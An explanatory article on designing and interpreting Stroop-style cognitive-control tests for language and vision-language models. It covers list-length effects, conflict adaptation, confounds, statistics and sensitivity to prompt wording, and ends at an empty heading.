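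A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Wang's figures give a correlation of −0.70 between the model rankings under the game rule and the glossary, and an average of −0.02 across the six possible pairs of wordings. A leaderboard based on one wording would have been almost no help in predicting the order under another. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a ranking needs to be compared across wordings before anyone relies on it.

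### Trials, prompts and what to report

The number of trials should depend on the smallest effect the tester wants to detect. If a model's accuracy drops as much as human accuracy does in CogBattery, from 97.6 to 92.5 percent, 200 independent trials of each type give a 95 percent confidence interval of about plus or minus 4.2 points around the drop. With 800 trials of each type, the interval narrows to about plus or minus 2.1 points. Ranking models takes more trials, because the difference between two models' congruency effects includes the sampling error of four accuracy scores.

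Repeated prompts cannot replace different items. De Langis and colleagues had 32 flanker rows and 30 versions of the prompt, which makes 960 answers per model. If a model finds a particular row hard in every version, those 30 answers are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. The effective number of trials is roughly

*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *N* is the number of answers, *m* the number per item and *r* the correlation between answers to the same item. With a correlation of 0.3, the 960 answers would be worth about 99. Extra wordings are still worth having, but a tester with a fixed budget should usually add items first. Repeated samples of the same prompt are most useful for closed models, where they give a rough estimate of probabilities that the tester cannot read directly.

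The analysis should use single trials instead of average percentages. A mixed logit model predicts the log-odds of each answer and lets difficulty vary across items, wordings and models. *Mirror symmetry and aging* explains that this avoids a problem with ordinary analysis of variance on percentages, which can produce intervals that run past 100 percent. A mixed model also represents uncertainty more accurately. Wang's figure of 0.114 for the link between prior preference and interference had an interval of 0.08 to 0.15 when the analysis allowed only for repeated use of the same items, and 0.01 to 0.21 in a mixed model with separate terms for items and models.

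A report should give each model's accuracy on congruent, incongruent and neutral trials, because the difference between conditions doesn't show whether accuracy was close to its maximum or minimum. It should count intrusions, other wrong answers and unusable replies separately, and include margins where the probabilities are available. The tester should choose the main measure and scale before seeing the results, then show whether the conclusion holds on the other scale and under each wording. If the tester also publishes the model's answer on every trial, with the exact model version, date and sampling settings, other researchers can calculate the average log-odds, which they can't calculate from published averages.

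## Testing whether the goal lasts over a long list

A model can name one ink colour correctly and still stop following the instruction ten items later. A test of goal maintenance therefore needs a series of items and a score for each position. The tester can lengthen the list, or keep it short and put more text between the instruction and the first item.

There is some reason to expect distance to matter. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to weight each earlier piece of text. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024), researchers trained small transformers on the n-back task. Accuracy fell as *n* rose, and it was higher at positions where the network gave more weight to the letter *n* steps back. But those networks had to look up a letter, and an instruction may not lose influence with distance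 in the same way.

Models rarely have trouble remembering the items themselves. In a word-learning test, Hou and colleagues found that models recalled an average of 13.5 of 16 words on the first trial, compared with 7.2 for people, because the models still had the list in their context.

### The forty-word test

The main test of list length comes from Jin Fan's laboratory at Queens College in New York. Patel, Wang and Fan summarised the results in *Supplementary Materials* in January 2025, and the full paper, *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, appeared in PNAS Nexus in June 2026. The researchers showed two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, images containing 1 to 40 words. There were five kinds of list, and the prompt asked the models either to read the words or to name the ink colours.

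| List | What it contained | Accuracy when naming the inks |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | Colour words in matching ink | Excellent, with a dip at 40 words |
| Incongruent | Colour words in conflicting ink | Fell steeply as the list grew |
| Mixed | Both kinds of colour word | Near zero on the conflicting words in long lists |
| Neutral words | Office terms | About 75 percent, apparently at 10 words |
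| Rows of X | As many letters as the colour words | Perfect or nearly so |

The models read the words almost perfectly, but on incongruent lists they named the ink colors less accurately as the lists grew longer. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* reports that GPT-4o correctly named 91 percent of the ink colors in 5-word lists, 57 percent in 10-word lists and 15 percent in 40-word lists. At 20 words, GPT-4o scored 22 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76 percent, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. Claude fell to 24 percent at 40 words.

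Press accounts differ on the lowest scores. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports that GPT-4o scored 1 percent on incongruent lists of both 20 and 40 words, and that Claude scored 10 percent at 40. These results are probably from the mixed lists. The journal's release reports near-zero accuracy on the conflicting words in mixed lists, and both the release and Patel's posts, suketupatel.bsky.social (2025), report 15 and 24 percent for incongruent lists of 40.

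People do far better than language models. Patel puts human accuracy at 97 percent over 1,500 words. Stroop's students, who had 100 words on each sheet, left uncorrected mistakes in only about 1 percent of their answers.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes the paper as finding only "slight" improvements over the earlier models, and adds that GPT-5 could do the task perfectly by writing and running code, which avoids the conflict. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that the newer models fell to near 0 percent on mixed lists, while the journal's release says only that their results were similar. The follow-up is fair evidence that the problem persisted in the newer models, but weak evidence of how severe it was. No published test of this kind appears to cover a model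 released in 2026, so these results don't show whether current models still fail.

### The case for a missing control system

Patel and colleagues argue that transformers lack top-down control, a mechanism that prioritizes the response a rule calls for from the start and keeps suppressing its rival. In their view, attention can only reduce the weight given to the reading habit, which stays available and takes over as the list grows. The near-perfect scores on rows of X support this argument, because they show that the models could see the inks and report a long series of them. The near-perfect reading scores show that the models could also work through a long list of words. The models failed when they had to name inks while the letters spelled something else.

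Another test, run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10 January 2025, provides much weaker evidence. The model received a 10-word incongruent image with no instructions. It recognised the Stroop task but named only 7 of the 10 inks correctly, which the journal's release presents as a gap between recognising a task and carrying it out. The score comes from a single list of ten words, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent. The errors also can't show that the model neglected an instruction, because it was given none.

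Giving a competing response less weight, without suppressing it, can also be enough to keep to the task goal if the constraint is strong enough. The network that Cohen and colleagues built reproduces the main human results even though its task signal never shuts off processing of the word.

The differences between models are hard to explain if the architecture sets the limit. On 20-word lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54 points higher than GPT-4o, though Patel and colleagues treat both as examples of the same transformer attention. Training, or the way each model processes images, must explain much of the failure.

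Patel's position is more moderate than the published abstract, which calls transformer attention "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts. Patel told Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," and expected models to handle longer lists with more training data. Patel would attribute that success to exposure to one task, not to general control. The argument is therefore hard to settle with Stroop lists alone, because a model that passes may just have been trained on similar lists. A long list of unfamiliar conflicts, such as words with temporary meanings, would be a fairer test of the general claim.

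### Counting the right answers

The published averages give some indication of what went wrong. GPT-4o's average number of right answers per list (accuracy multiplied by list length) hardly changed across list lengths.

| Words in the list | GPT-4o's accuracy | Right answers per list | Accuracy predicted by a constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 | 91% |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 | 84% |
| 20 | 22% | 4.4 | 73% |
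| 40 | 15% | 6.0 | 56% |

The last column supposes that the model starts by naming inks, has the same chance of slipping into reading at every item, and never recovers. If *q* is the chance of getting through one item without slipping, the expected accuracy on an incongruent list of *n* words is

(*q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ) ÷ *n*

A *q* of 0.969 reproduces the result for lists of 5 words but predicts far too many correct answers on longer lists. GPT-4o's scores look more like those of a model that names about five ink colors and then switches to reading the words, however long the list is.

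Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results do not fit that pattern. It got about 15 ink colors right in a list of 20, but fewer than 10 (24 percent) in a list of 40. If the goal had simply worn off as the answers accumulated, Claude should have done about as well on the first 20 items of the longer list as on the whole shorter list, because it had written the same number of answers at each point. It would then have got at least 15 of the 40 right, or about 38 percent.

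The extra words therefore seem to have lowered accuracy before the model reached them, which is possible because a model receives the whole image before it writes its first answer. Twenty more words might crowd the picture, or they might make the model more likely to read the words instead of naming the inks from the start. In the second case, the 24 percent could be an average of some lists with every ink right and many with none. Scores for each position in each list would show which explanation is correct.

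### Losing the place

A model that skips an item may still name the later inks correctly, but one position too early. Suppose the inks are red, blue, green, yellow and brown, and the model leaves out green. It answers "red, blue, yellow, brown", and a scorer who compares the answers position by position marks only two of the five as right.

When a model loses its place, its mistakes can look like a deeper failure. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Freitas, 2026) shows this in a different setting. Other researchers had taken the mistakes of TaxiGPT, a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan, as evidence that it had no coherent map of the streets. Freitas found that it did represent the streets and intersections. It made mistakes because its representations of different intersections interfered with one another, so it lost track of where it was.

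The models named the inks correctly in the rows of X, which largely rules out a general problem of this kind in the Stroop lists. Those strings differ only in length and colour, which should, if anything, make it harder for a model to keep its place. With real words, a model might still attach one word's ink to its neighbour, and the rows of X do not rule this out.

Wrong answers can help show whether a model has lost its place in the list or switched to reading the words. A model that has lost its place but still names inks will be right by luck about one time in six if six colours appear equally often. Accuracy on the conflicting words in long mixed lists was near zero, which suggests reading. GPT-4o's 15 percent on incongruent lists is harder to interpret, because a complete switch to reading would give 0 percent and guessing among six or seven colours would give about 15 percent. The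 January 2025 summary described incongruent accuracy as falling "toward chance levels", while the 2026 abstract describes a "near-total performance collapse". Counting intrusion errors at each position would show which description fits.

### Crowded images

Forty words in one picture may leave less room for each, but the letters were large enough for the models to identify the colour of rows of X and to read the words almost perfectly. Patel adds that the images did not reach the models' processing limits.

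These controls cannot detect a colour signal that has weakened but is still usable. Crowding could act like a weak task signal in Cohen and colleagues' network, leaving a model with enough information about the colour to succeed on the X's but too little to resist the word GREEN. The model could still score perfectly on the neutral list, so the tester would need to measure log-probability margins or use a harder neutral list on which the model makes some mistakes.

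Accuracy on office words, which do not name colours, was about 75 percent, apparently on lists of 10 words. GPT-4o scored 57 percent on incongruent lists of that length. If the 75 percent applies to GPT-4o, then 25 of the 43 points it lost on incongruent lists could be lost even without a competing colour word. In people, too, the meaning of a neutral word can affect colour naming, according to *Irrelevant Task Difficulty Modulates the Emergence of Task Conflict*. For a model, the kind of mistake matters more than the percentage. If the model answers "stapler" when that word appears in red ink, it has switched to reading. If it gives the colour of the next word, it has probably lost its place, and if it gives some unrelated colour, it may not have seen the ink clearly.

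### Copying earlier answers

In this test, a model writes its answers one after another in a single reply. If it gives the competing response instead of the correct one on one or two items, it could start copying that error in later answers, as in the run of copied errors Hu and Lewis produced in the n-back task.

None of the neutral lists rules out copying. Rows of X contain no word to read, so a run of word-reading answers cannot begin. On congruent lists, reading the word and naming the ink give the same answer, so copying the wrong rule causes no errors. On the office words, reading errors could start and spread, so that list is also compatible with copying.

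Copying would also explain why mixed lists were harder than incongruent ones. Every correct answer on an incongruent list differs from the printed word, so it is a clear example of naming the ink color. A mixed list also has congruent items, where naming the ink and reading the word give the same answer. After several of these, the earlier answers look much like those of a model that is reading the words. A fading goal predicts the same difference, since people also lose the goal more often when many items are congruent. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester has to control the earlier answers.

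### A better design

A stronger test would vary list length and the amount of conflict independently, and would also change how the items reach the model. The table shows which causes of error could affect the fortieth item under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Crowded image | Losing the place | Own earlier errors | Distance from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 words in one image | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
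| One word per image in one conversation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with earlier answers replaced by correct ones | No | No | No | Yes |
| One word after unrelated text of the same length | No | No | No | Yes |
| One word in a new conversation | No | No | No | No |

Testing each word in a new conversation measures how often the model reads the word instead of naming its color right after the instruction. If a model makes few errors in new conversations but many at the end of a 40-turn conversation, something about the sequence causes the extra errors, and crowding can be ruled out. If replacing the model's previous answers with correct ones removes the decline, the model was probably copying its own mistakes.

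Each correct answer can also help the model, because it is an example of naming the ink. The design therefore includes unrelated text for comparison. If a model does well after 39 correct answers but poorly after an equal amount of unrelated text, distance from the instruction is enough on its own to weaken it, and the model needs the examples to stay on the task.

When all the words are in one image, the tester can vary the amount of conflict while keeping the layout fixed. Every image has 40 positions and the same letter size, and rows of X fill the positions without a colour word. The tester can start with a single incongruent word at position 35, so that it appears late in a full image with no conflict before it. If the model names its ink correctly, length and crowding alone do not cause the failure, and the tester can add colour words to the earlier positions until accuracy drops. The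 tester should also try the same word at position 5, since the model may see some parts of an image more easily than others.

The prompt should specify the reading order, as Hu did even for images of two words, and ask for numbered answers. The tester can then score each list twice, once strictly by number and once after allowing for skipped or repeated items. A large difference means the model was losing its place in the list.

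Reminders partway through the list show whether a decline in accuracy is reversible. In a conversation with one word per image, the tester restates the instruction before item 21, then compares accuracy on items 21 to 25 with accuracy on the same items in a copy that has an irrelevant sentence in place of the reminder. If the goal was fading, accuracy should jump after the reminder and then gradually decline again. Reminding the model before every item, as described earlier, estimates what share of errors comes from a lost goal, while a single reminder shows how long its benefit lasts. If the single reminder has no effect, the tester should repeat the comparison with the first 20 answers corrected, because a long run of wrong answers may influence the model more than one restated instruction.

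With a single crowded image, the tester cannot interrupt the model's reply to restate the rule, but can split the task into two requests, the first for items 1 to 20 and the second for items 21 to 40. In one version the second request restates the rule, and in the other it just says to continue. The image is equally crowded in both, so a difference in accuracy comes from the reminder.

Answers from a long list provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers. If a model usually switches to reading once and never switches back, each list contains only one informative event. Twenty lists of 40 words produce 800 answers, but if answers from the same list have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much evidence as 39 independent answers. A tester with a limited budget should therefore run many different lists at a few lengths, with conflicting words appearing equally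 often in early and late positions.

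## Testing whether control rises after conflict

A long list can show a model getting worse at following its instruction. In people, the ability to follow an instruction also seems to improve at times. Gratton, Coles and Donchin reported in 1992 that the flanker effect was smaller right after an incongruent trial than right after a congruent one. Researchers have since found the same pattern many times in other tasks, according to *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* (2026). The neutral name for this pattern is the congruency sequence effect, but many psychologists call it conflict adaptation because they take it as a sign that people focus harder on the task after a conflict.

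### The sequence effect as a number

To measure the effect, a researcher sorts trials into four groups by their own type and the type of the trial before. CI stands for an incongruent trial that follows a congruent one, II for an incongruent trial that follows another incongruent one, and so on. With reaction times,

sequence effect = (CI − CC) − (II − IC)

The first bracket is the congruency effect after a congruent trial, and the second is the effect after an incongruent trial. For accuracy or log-probability margins, where higher is better, the formula becomes (CC − CI) − (IC − II). In both versions, a positive result means the congruency effect shrank after a conflict.

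Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014), in *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0*, gave 24 students a Stroop task in which half the trials were congruent. The averages they report imply these four reaction times, in milliseconds:

| Previous trial | Congruent now | Incongruent now | Congruency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 609 | 730 | 121 |
| Incongruent | 641 | 740 | 99 |

The sequence effect is 121 − 99 = 22 milliseconds. It arose because, after an incongruent trial, responses slowed by 32 milliseconds on congruent trials but by only 10 milliseconds on incongruent ones. Duthoo and colleagues note that people tend to slow down after a conflict, which can hide an improvement. The error rate on incongruent trials did improve, falling from about 4.3 percent after a congruent trial to about 2.5 percent after an incongruent one.

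A researcher who compared only II with CI would therefore have found that people were slower but more accurate after a conflict. The full formula avoids this problem because it cancels out any effect that a difficult trial has equally on every response that follows.

### A monitor for conflict

The network that Cohen and colleagues built has no way to strengthen its task signal after a difficult trial. Botvinick and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this in their 2001 conflict-monitoring theory. In the theory, the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the brain's frontal lobes, registers how strongly two responses are active at once and adjusts attention for the next trial. *Strategic attention to memory* (2026) explains that the model multiplies the activations of the competing responses, then activates the task units in proportion to the result.

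The earlier example of GREEN in red ink shows roughly how this works, if we treat the support for each answer as its activation. With the task signal at full strength, "red" had 0.90 and "green" had 0.41, so the conflict is 0.90 × 0.41, or 0.37. If "green" had only 0.05, the conflict would be about 0.05 and control would decrease.

With no task signal, "red" had 0.14 and "green" still had 0.41, so the conflict was only 0.06. Such a monitor can strengthen a goal that is still active, but it would barely respond once the goal was gone, because the wrong answer then has little competition.

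The theory also explains the proportion congruency effect, in which the congruency effect is smaller when most trials in a list are incongruent. Frequent conflicts keep raising control, which falls during long stretches without conflict. Kane and Engle relied on this when they used mostly congruent lists to reveal failures to keep the task goal in mind.

In *Is conflict adaptation adaptive?*, Schmidt (2023) questions whether such a mechanism would help anyone. If half the trials are congruent and the order is random, a conflict on one trial doesn't help predict whether the next will have one. People would do just as well overall if they relaxed after a conflict and concentrated after a congruent trial, and better still if they ignored the word as much as possible throughout.

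Relaxing control is hard to justify even when conflict is rare. Suppose that 75 percent of the trials in a list are congruent, and that relaxing control saves *g* milliseconds on each congruent trial but adds *l* milliseconds to each incongruent one. It saves time overall only if 0.75*g* is more than 0.25*l*, so *l* has to be less than three times *g*. But in the picture-naming experiment described at the start, conflicting words slowed people down more than five times as much as matching words sped them up.

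One reply is that distractions outside the laboratory tend to come in clusters, so raising control after conflict is useful there. Another is that small adjustments after each trial add up to a useful level of control for the whole list. Schmidt answers that the sequence effect and the proportion congruency effect should then be correlated, but studies have found that they are not. Botvinick and colleagues also needed entirely different control settings to simulate the two effects. These findings don't rule the theory out, but they make simpler explanations worth taking seriously.

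### Repeated features and learned pairings

The simplest rival explanation is repetition. In a Stroop task with only red and green, an incongruent trial after RED in red must be RED in green or GREEN in red, so exactly one feature repeats. The same is true of a congruent trial after an incongruent one. In CC and II pairs, either both features repeat or both change. Hommel, Proctor and Vu found that people respond quickly when all features repeat or all change, and slowly when only some repeat. This makes responses fast in CC and II pairs and slow in CI and IC pairs, which produces a positive sequence effect even if control never changes. When Mayr, Awh and Laurey removed exact repetitions from a flanker experiment in 2003, the effect disappeared.

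Using more colours makes repetitions rarer, but if half the trials are still congruent, the word predicts its ink colour. With six colours, a tester who picks the incongruent inks at random will show RED in red 50 percent of the time and in each of the other five inks 10 percent of the time. People can learn this and prepare to say "red" whenever they see RED, which helps on congruent trials and hurts on incongruent ones.

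Psychologists call this contingency learning. It can directly explain the proportion congruency effect, because each word predicts its own colour better when a list has more congruent trials. Schmidt argues that it can also explain the sequence effect. Studies by Mordkoff and by Schmidt and De Houwer support this, since they found no sequence effect when each word predicted every colour equally well.

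Duthoo and colleagues doubt those two results. With four colours and random pairing, 75 percent of the trials were incongruent, which may have kept control high throughout and left little room for it to rise after each conflict. The two studies also removed repetitions only after collecting the data, so their conclusions depended on a small and unusual subset of trials.

### Designs that exclude both

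In 2019 Braem and colleagues, who included researchers from both sides of the dispute, published *Measuring adaptive control in conflict tasks*. The paper gives agreed ways to measure four signs of adaptive control: the sequence effect and three versions of the proportion congruency effect.

Duthoo and colleagues designed a Stroop task that removes both problems from the sequence effect. They used six colours and showed each word in only two inks, its own and one other. One group of students, for example, saw RED only in red and blue, equally often, so the word did not predict which of the two inks would appear. No word or ink carried over from one trial to the next, and the four kinds of consecutive trial pairs occurred equally often. The 22-millisecond effect in the table comes from this design, so neither repetition nor the pairing of words with inks can easily explain it.

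Their flanker results were less consistent. In the first experiment, the flanker effect was 35 milliseconds after a congruent trial and 37 after an incongruent one. In an exact repeat with new students, the effect was 44 milliseconds after a congruent trial and 24 after an incongruent one. When the flankers appeared 250 milliseconds before the target, which increased the conflict, the corresponding figures were 104 and 67. *Distributional analyses reveal the individual differences in congruency sequence effect* (2022) also found a smaller congruency effect after incongruent trials in a Stroop task, but not with letter flankers. The Stroop task is therefore the better starting point for testing models.

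A common solution for the proportion congruency effect is to divide the colours into two sets. Words from one set create the imbalance, for example by appearing mostly in matching ink. Words from the other set have an even mix of matching and mismatching ink in every list, and the researcher measures the congruency effect only on these words. If the effect changes with the make-up of the list, the way these words are paired with inks cannot explain the change.

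Even the cleaner designs do not rule out every other explanation. Tomat, Wendt and colleagues (2021) list the sequence of congruency levels as one of the remaining problems in *Adjustments of selective attention to response conflict*. CC and II pairs repeat the type of trial, while CI and IC pairs change it. If people respond better when a trial is the same type as the last, the formula will again give a positive result.

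### Two coloured words in one image

Hu adapted the sequence test for vision-language models in October 2025. Each image contained two colour words, side by side or one above the other, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. The score was the log-probability the model gave to the correct second answer. Hu tested 13 open-weight models from the Gemma, InternVL, Molmo and Qwen families.

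The two words shared no colours, either as words or as inks. This rule limits the number of possible images, because a congruent first word uses one of the six colours and leaves five for the second word, while an incongruent first word uses two and leaves four.

| Pair | Ways to make the first word | Ways to make the second | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| CI | 6 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 120 |
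| IC | 6 × 5 = 30 | 4 | 120 |
| II | 6 × 5 = 30 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 360 |

That makes 630 images for each arrangement. Each of the 30 possible incongruent items, such as GREEN in red, appears as the second word in four CI images and 12 II images. The items are equally common within each set, so a difference between the two averages can't come from some colours being harder to name than others.

The design removes the main confounds found in human studies. No feature repeats within an image, which excludes priming and partial repetitions. A person who worked through all 630 images would see far more conflict than agreement and might learn from it, but a model that receives each image as a separate prompt carries nothing over, so it cannot learn across images that a word predicts a colour. The design does not remove the problem that Tomat and colleagues describe, because II repeats the type of trial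 and CI does not.

In both arrangements, 12 of the 13 models gave the correct second answer a higher probability after an incongruent first word than after a congruent one. If each model were equally likely to show a difference in either direction, at least 12 would show one in this direction about once in 585 attempts. The evidence is weaker than that because models from the same family share much of their training.

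Qwen2.5 VL 72B, which named every ink correctly in every condition, was the exception to the usual pattern. Hu suspects a ceiling effect, which is plausible, although the 32B version also got everything right and still showed the pattern. The difference was large enough to affect the answers of at least one model, InternVL 3.5 4B. Before Hu switched off any of its internal parts, it made errors on 17.5 percent of second words in CI images and 2.5 percent in II images.

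Hu's conclusion depends on comparing CI with II, which is only half of the formula. The invented margins below show why the other half is needed.

| | CC | CI | IC | II | Sequence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 6 | 12 | 8 | (12 − 6) − (12 − 8) = 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 6 | 12 | 8 | (10 − 6) − (12 − 8) = 0 |

Both models do better on II than on CI. In Model B, an incongruent first word raises every later margin by 2, including those on congruent items, so the congruency effect stays the same. A tester should use margins for this comparison, because the ceiling on log-probabilities could hide the gain on IC trials and make Model B look like Model A.

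### Whether the first word explains the task

Hu raises a more serious problem, which the full formula cannot solve. An incongruent first word may help a model understand the task because, as in the mixed forty-word lists, the answer "red" to GREEN in red ink fits only colour naming, while the same answer to RED in red ink also fits reading.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's behaviour reflects an 80 percent chance that the task is to name inks and a 20 percent chance that it is to read words. Suppose also that following the ink rule gives the ink colour 95 percent of the time, and following the word rule gives it 5 percent of the time. After a congruent first word the chances are still 80 and 20, and accuracy on an incongruent second word is

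0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

If the first word is incongruent and the model has correctly answered with its ink, the chance that the task is colour naming rises to

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.987

Accuracy on the second word is then about 94 percent, a gain of 17 points, which is close to the 15 points in InternVL 3.5 4B. The calculation produces this gain without any rise in control after a conflict. Accuracy on congruent second words would not change, since both rules give the right answer, so the sequence effect would also be positive.

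Hu made the ambiguity less likely by instructing the models to name the inks and adding, "Do not read what the words say." But models that could not take this as a separate system instruction got a shorter version after the image. Hu and Lewis's n-back experiments also showed that a model can receive clear instructions and still give more weight to the examples it is shown.

In people, it is hard to tell whether an incongruent trial clarifies the task or raises control, because the trial may remind them of the instruction. For a model, the two explanations lead to different practical advice. If conflict only removes doubt about the task, one good example in the prompt should have the same effect.

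### Starting with a neutral word

A neutral first word can separate the two accounts, because it can show which rule applies without creating a conflict between colours. If the first item is "chair" in red ink, the answer "red" cannot come from reading the word, so it identifies the task as clearly as the same answer to GREEN in red ink. But because "chair" names no colour, the model has no competing colour to suppress.

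The table gives each account's prediction for the second word, which is always incongruent.

| First word, in red ink | Rival colour? | Does the answer "red" identify the task? | If conflict raises control | If the first word clarifies the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | No | No | Lower accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| XXXX | No | Partly | Lower accuracy | In between |
| chair | No | Yes | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy |
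| GREEN | Yes | Yes | Higher accuracy | Higher accuracy |

The row of X's only partly shows which task to do. It contains no word to read, so a model could name its colour and still read the next item. "Chair" is a word, so reading it may still compete with naming its ink, and a version of the theory that counts this as conflict would predict a small improvement on the next item. If accuracy after "chair" matches accuracy after RED, clarification is unlikely. If accuracy after "chair" matches accuracy after GREEN, and XXXX makes little difference, clarification explains the data better, though conflict between tasks remains possible.

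Neutral words also fit easily into Hu's design. A neutral word in one of six inks leaves five colours for the second word and its ink, so each neutral word gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 images, as many as the CI condition. Each incongruent second item again appears four times. Neutral and CI images both use three colours, while II images use four, so comparing "chair" with a congruent RED also keeps the number of colours constant.

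To strengthen the test, the tester can also remove the ambiguity in advance by adding a sentence such as "If GREEN is printed in red ink, answer red" before every image. The gap between CI and II should then shrink sharply if the first word had been clarifying the task, but most of it should remain if conflict in the image raises control.

The tester can also put the correct ink colour in the reply as the first answer and score only what comes next. Otherwise some of the II trials will follow a wrong first answer, such as "green" for GREEN in red, which is an example of the wrong task and would make the improvement after conflict look smaller than it is. Excluding those trials afterwards would be a poor substitute, because it would keep mainly the images on which the model was already doing well.

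The same reasoning applies to the proportion congruency effect. Mostly congruent and mostly incongruent lists differ both in how often conflict occurs and in how many of the earlier answers fit both tasks. A tester can separate these factors by comparing a list that is 75 percent congruent and 25 percent incongruent with one that is 75 percent neutral and 25 percent incongruent, since conflict between colours is equally frequent in both. If the model does much better on the incongruent items in the neutral list, examples whose answers fit both tasks caused a large part of its difficulty in the congruent list.

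### What the forty-word test says about adaptation

The abstract of the study by Patel and colleagues does not show whether the models adapted from one trial to the next, although it seems to contradict Hu. The abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, describes "a failure to up-regulate control adaptively under rising interference." Interference rises there because the list gets longer, and the evidence for the failure is that accuracy falls. Showing a sequence effect requires accuracy broken down by the type of the previous word, which neither the abstract nor the release from PNAS Nexus reports.

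| | Hu | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Words in an image | 2 | 1 to 40 |
| Main models | 13 open-weight models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| What changes | Type of the first word | Length and type of list |
| Score | Probability of the correct second answer | Accuracy across the list |
| Shared colours | None within an image | Unavoidable in long lists |

Patel and colleagues' lists are also poorly suited to finding a sequence effect. A fully incongruent list contains only II pairs, and a fully congruent one only CC pairs. Only mixed lists contain all four kinds of pair, and in those lists accuracy on the incongruent words fell to near zero as the lists grew longer. A model that gets almost every incongruent word wrong can hardly do worse after a congruent word than after an incongruent one.

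The comparison between lists is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that the models fail to adapt to conflict. In long lists, both models did better on incongruent words when every word was incongruent than when some were congruent, as in the human proportion congruency effect. Control may have risen with conflict, or the models may have benefited from the lack of ambiguous earlier answers. Either way, the evidence for a failure to adapt comes from the effect of list length, and longer lists add crowding and accumulated errors as well as conflict.

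Both sets of results could be right. A model's control might rise slightly after one conflict, but the model could still stop following the task instruction over a long list if whatever weakens the instruction has a stronger effect. Conflict-monitoring theory gives a reason to expect this, since a model with a built-in conflict monitor would benefit little from it after switching to reading the words.

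A direct test would use mixed lists of about five words, a length at which GPT-4o named most inks correctly on incongruent lists. The tester would make half the words congruent, avoid repeating any colour between neighbours, and spread the four kinds of pair evenly across positions. Replacing the model's earlier answers with correct ones would keep one mistake from affecting the rest of the list. Adding neutral words would also test the clarification account.

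Such a test needs many trials, because the sequence effect is calculated from four scores, each with its own sampling error. If accuracy is near 90 percent in every group, 120 independent trials in each give a 95 percent interval of about plus or minus 11 points. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points, roughly the size of the effect on errors in the students, takes about 3,500 trials per group. Hu's design has only 30 CC images per arrangement, so a tester who wants to use the full formula would need to add colours or rely on margins.

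## Ruling out wording, test recognition and workarounds

A small change in the wording of the instruction can alter a model's score more than the conflict does, even in a test with thousands of well-balanced trials. A model's training data also almost certainly includes descriptions of the Stroop task, and the model may be able to avoid the conflict by writing out steps or running a program. These last two problems are less common with people in a laboratory.

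### The same request in different words

In the coloured-word test by Teker and colleagues, Qwen2-VL scored 60.0 percent when the instruction asked only for the ink colour of the text, and 31.1 percent when a longer instruction to name the ink colour included "Ignore the written word". The model got all ten congruent images right with both instructions.

Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it. They also report scores for nine prompts, one of which repeats the shorter instruction.

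| Main part of the prompt | Ink colour named |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image." | 88% |
| "Return only the ink color shown in the image." | 83% |
| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 58% |
| "state the ink color of the printed word" | 48% |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% |
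| "State the ink color of the letters." | 37% |
| "Read the image and give only the ink color" | 31% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

The priming explanation fits these scores poorly. The prompt with the lowest score doesn't mention the written word, and the one that tells the model not to name it ranked sixth. Two prompts that both ask for the colour of the letters scored 97 and 37 percent. Teker and colleagues describe the three best prompts as the clearest and most narrowly targeted, but "Ink color only" seems at least as narrow.

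About half of the 36 possible pairs of these prompts differ by at least as much as the original two. Almost any change of wording could produce a gap of that size, so we can't tell from it which change mattered.

The percentages also seem to cover all 100 images, because no whole number of images out of 90 rounds to 45 percent. If the model again got every congruent image right, its scores on incongruent images ranged from about 16 to 97 percent, and it scored about 53 percent with the repeated prompt, compared with 60 percent the first time.

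The other five models that write their own answers were asked only the ambiguous question about the colour of the word. Teker and colleagues call this question "intentionally underspecified", but contradict themselves by writing that the instruction explicitly asks for the ink colour, which is their reason for counting an answer that gives only the ink colour as correct. They also compare the ambiguity to the human Stroop task, although experimenters tell people which feature to name. Kosmos-2's score of zero is therefore good evidence that it names the word by default, but doesn't show whether it would follow a clear instruction.

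A prompt that helps one model can hurt another. De Langis and colleagues added strategy advice to the prompt for a card-sorting task, then arranged the advice under headings. Qwen2 72B's accuracy rose from 32 to 48 percent with the advice and to 52 percent with the headings. Gemma 2 27B's rose from 31 to 41 percent with the advice but fell to 20 percent with the headings. A tester who refines a prompt on one model may therefore give that model an advantage over the others.

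### Does forbidding a word make it more likely?

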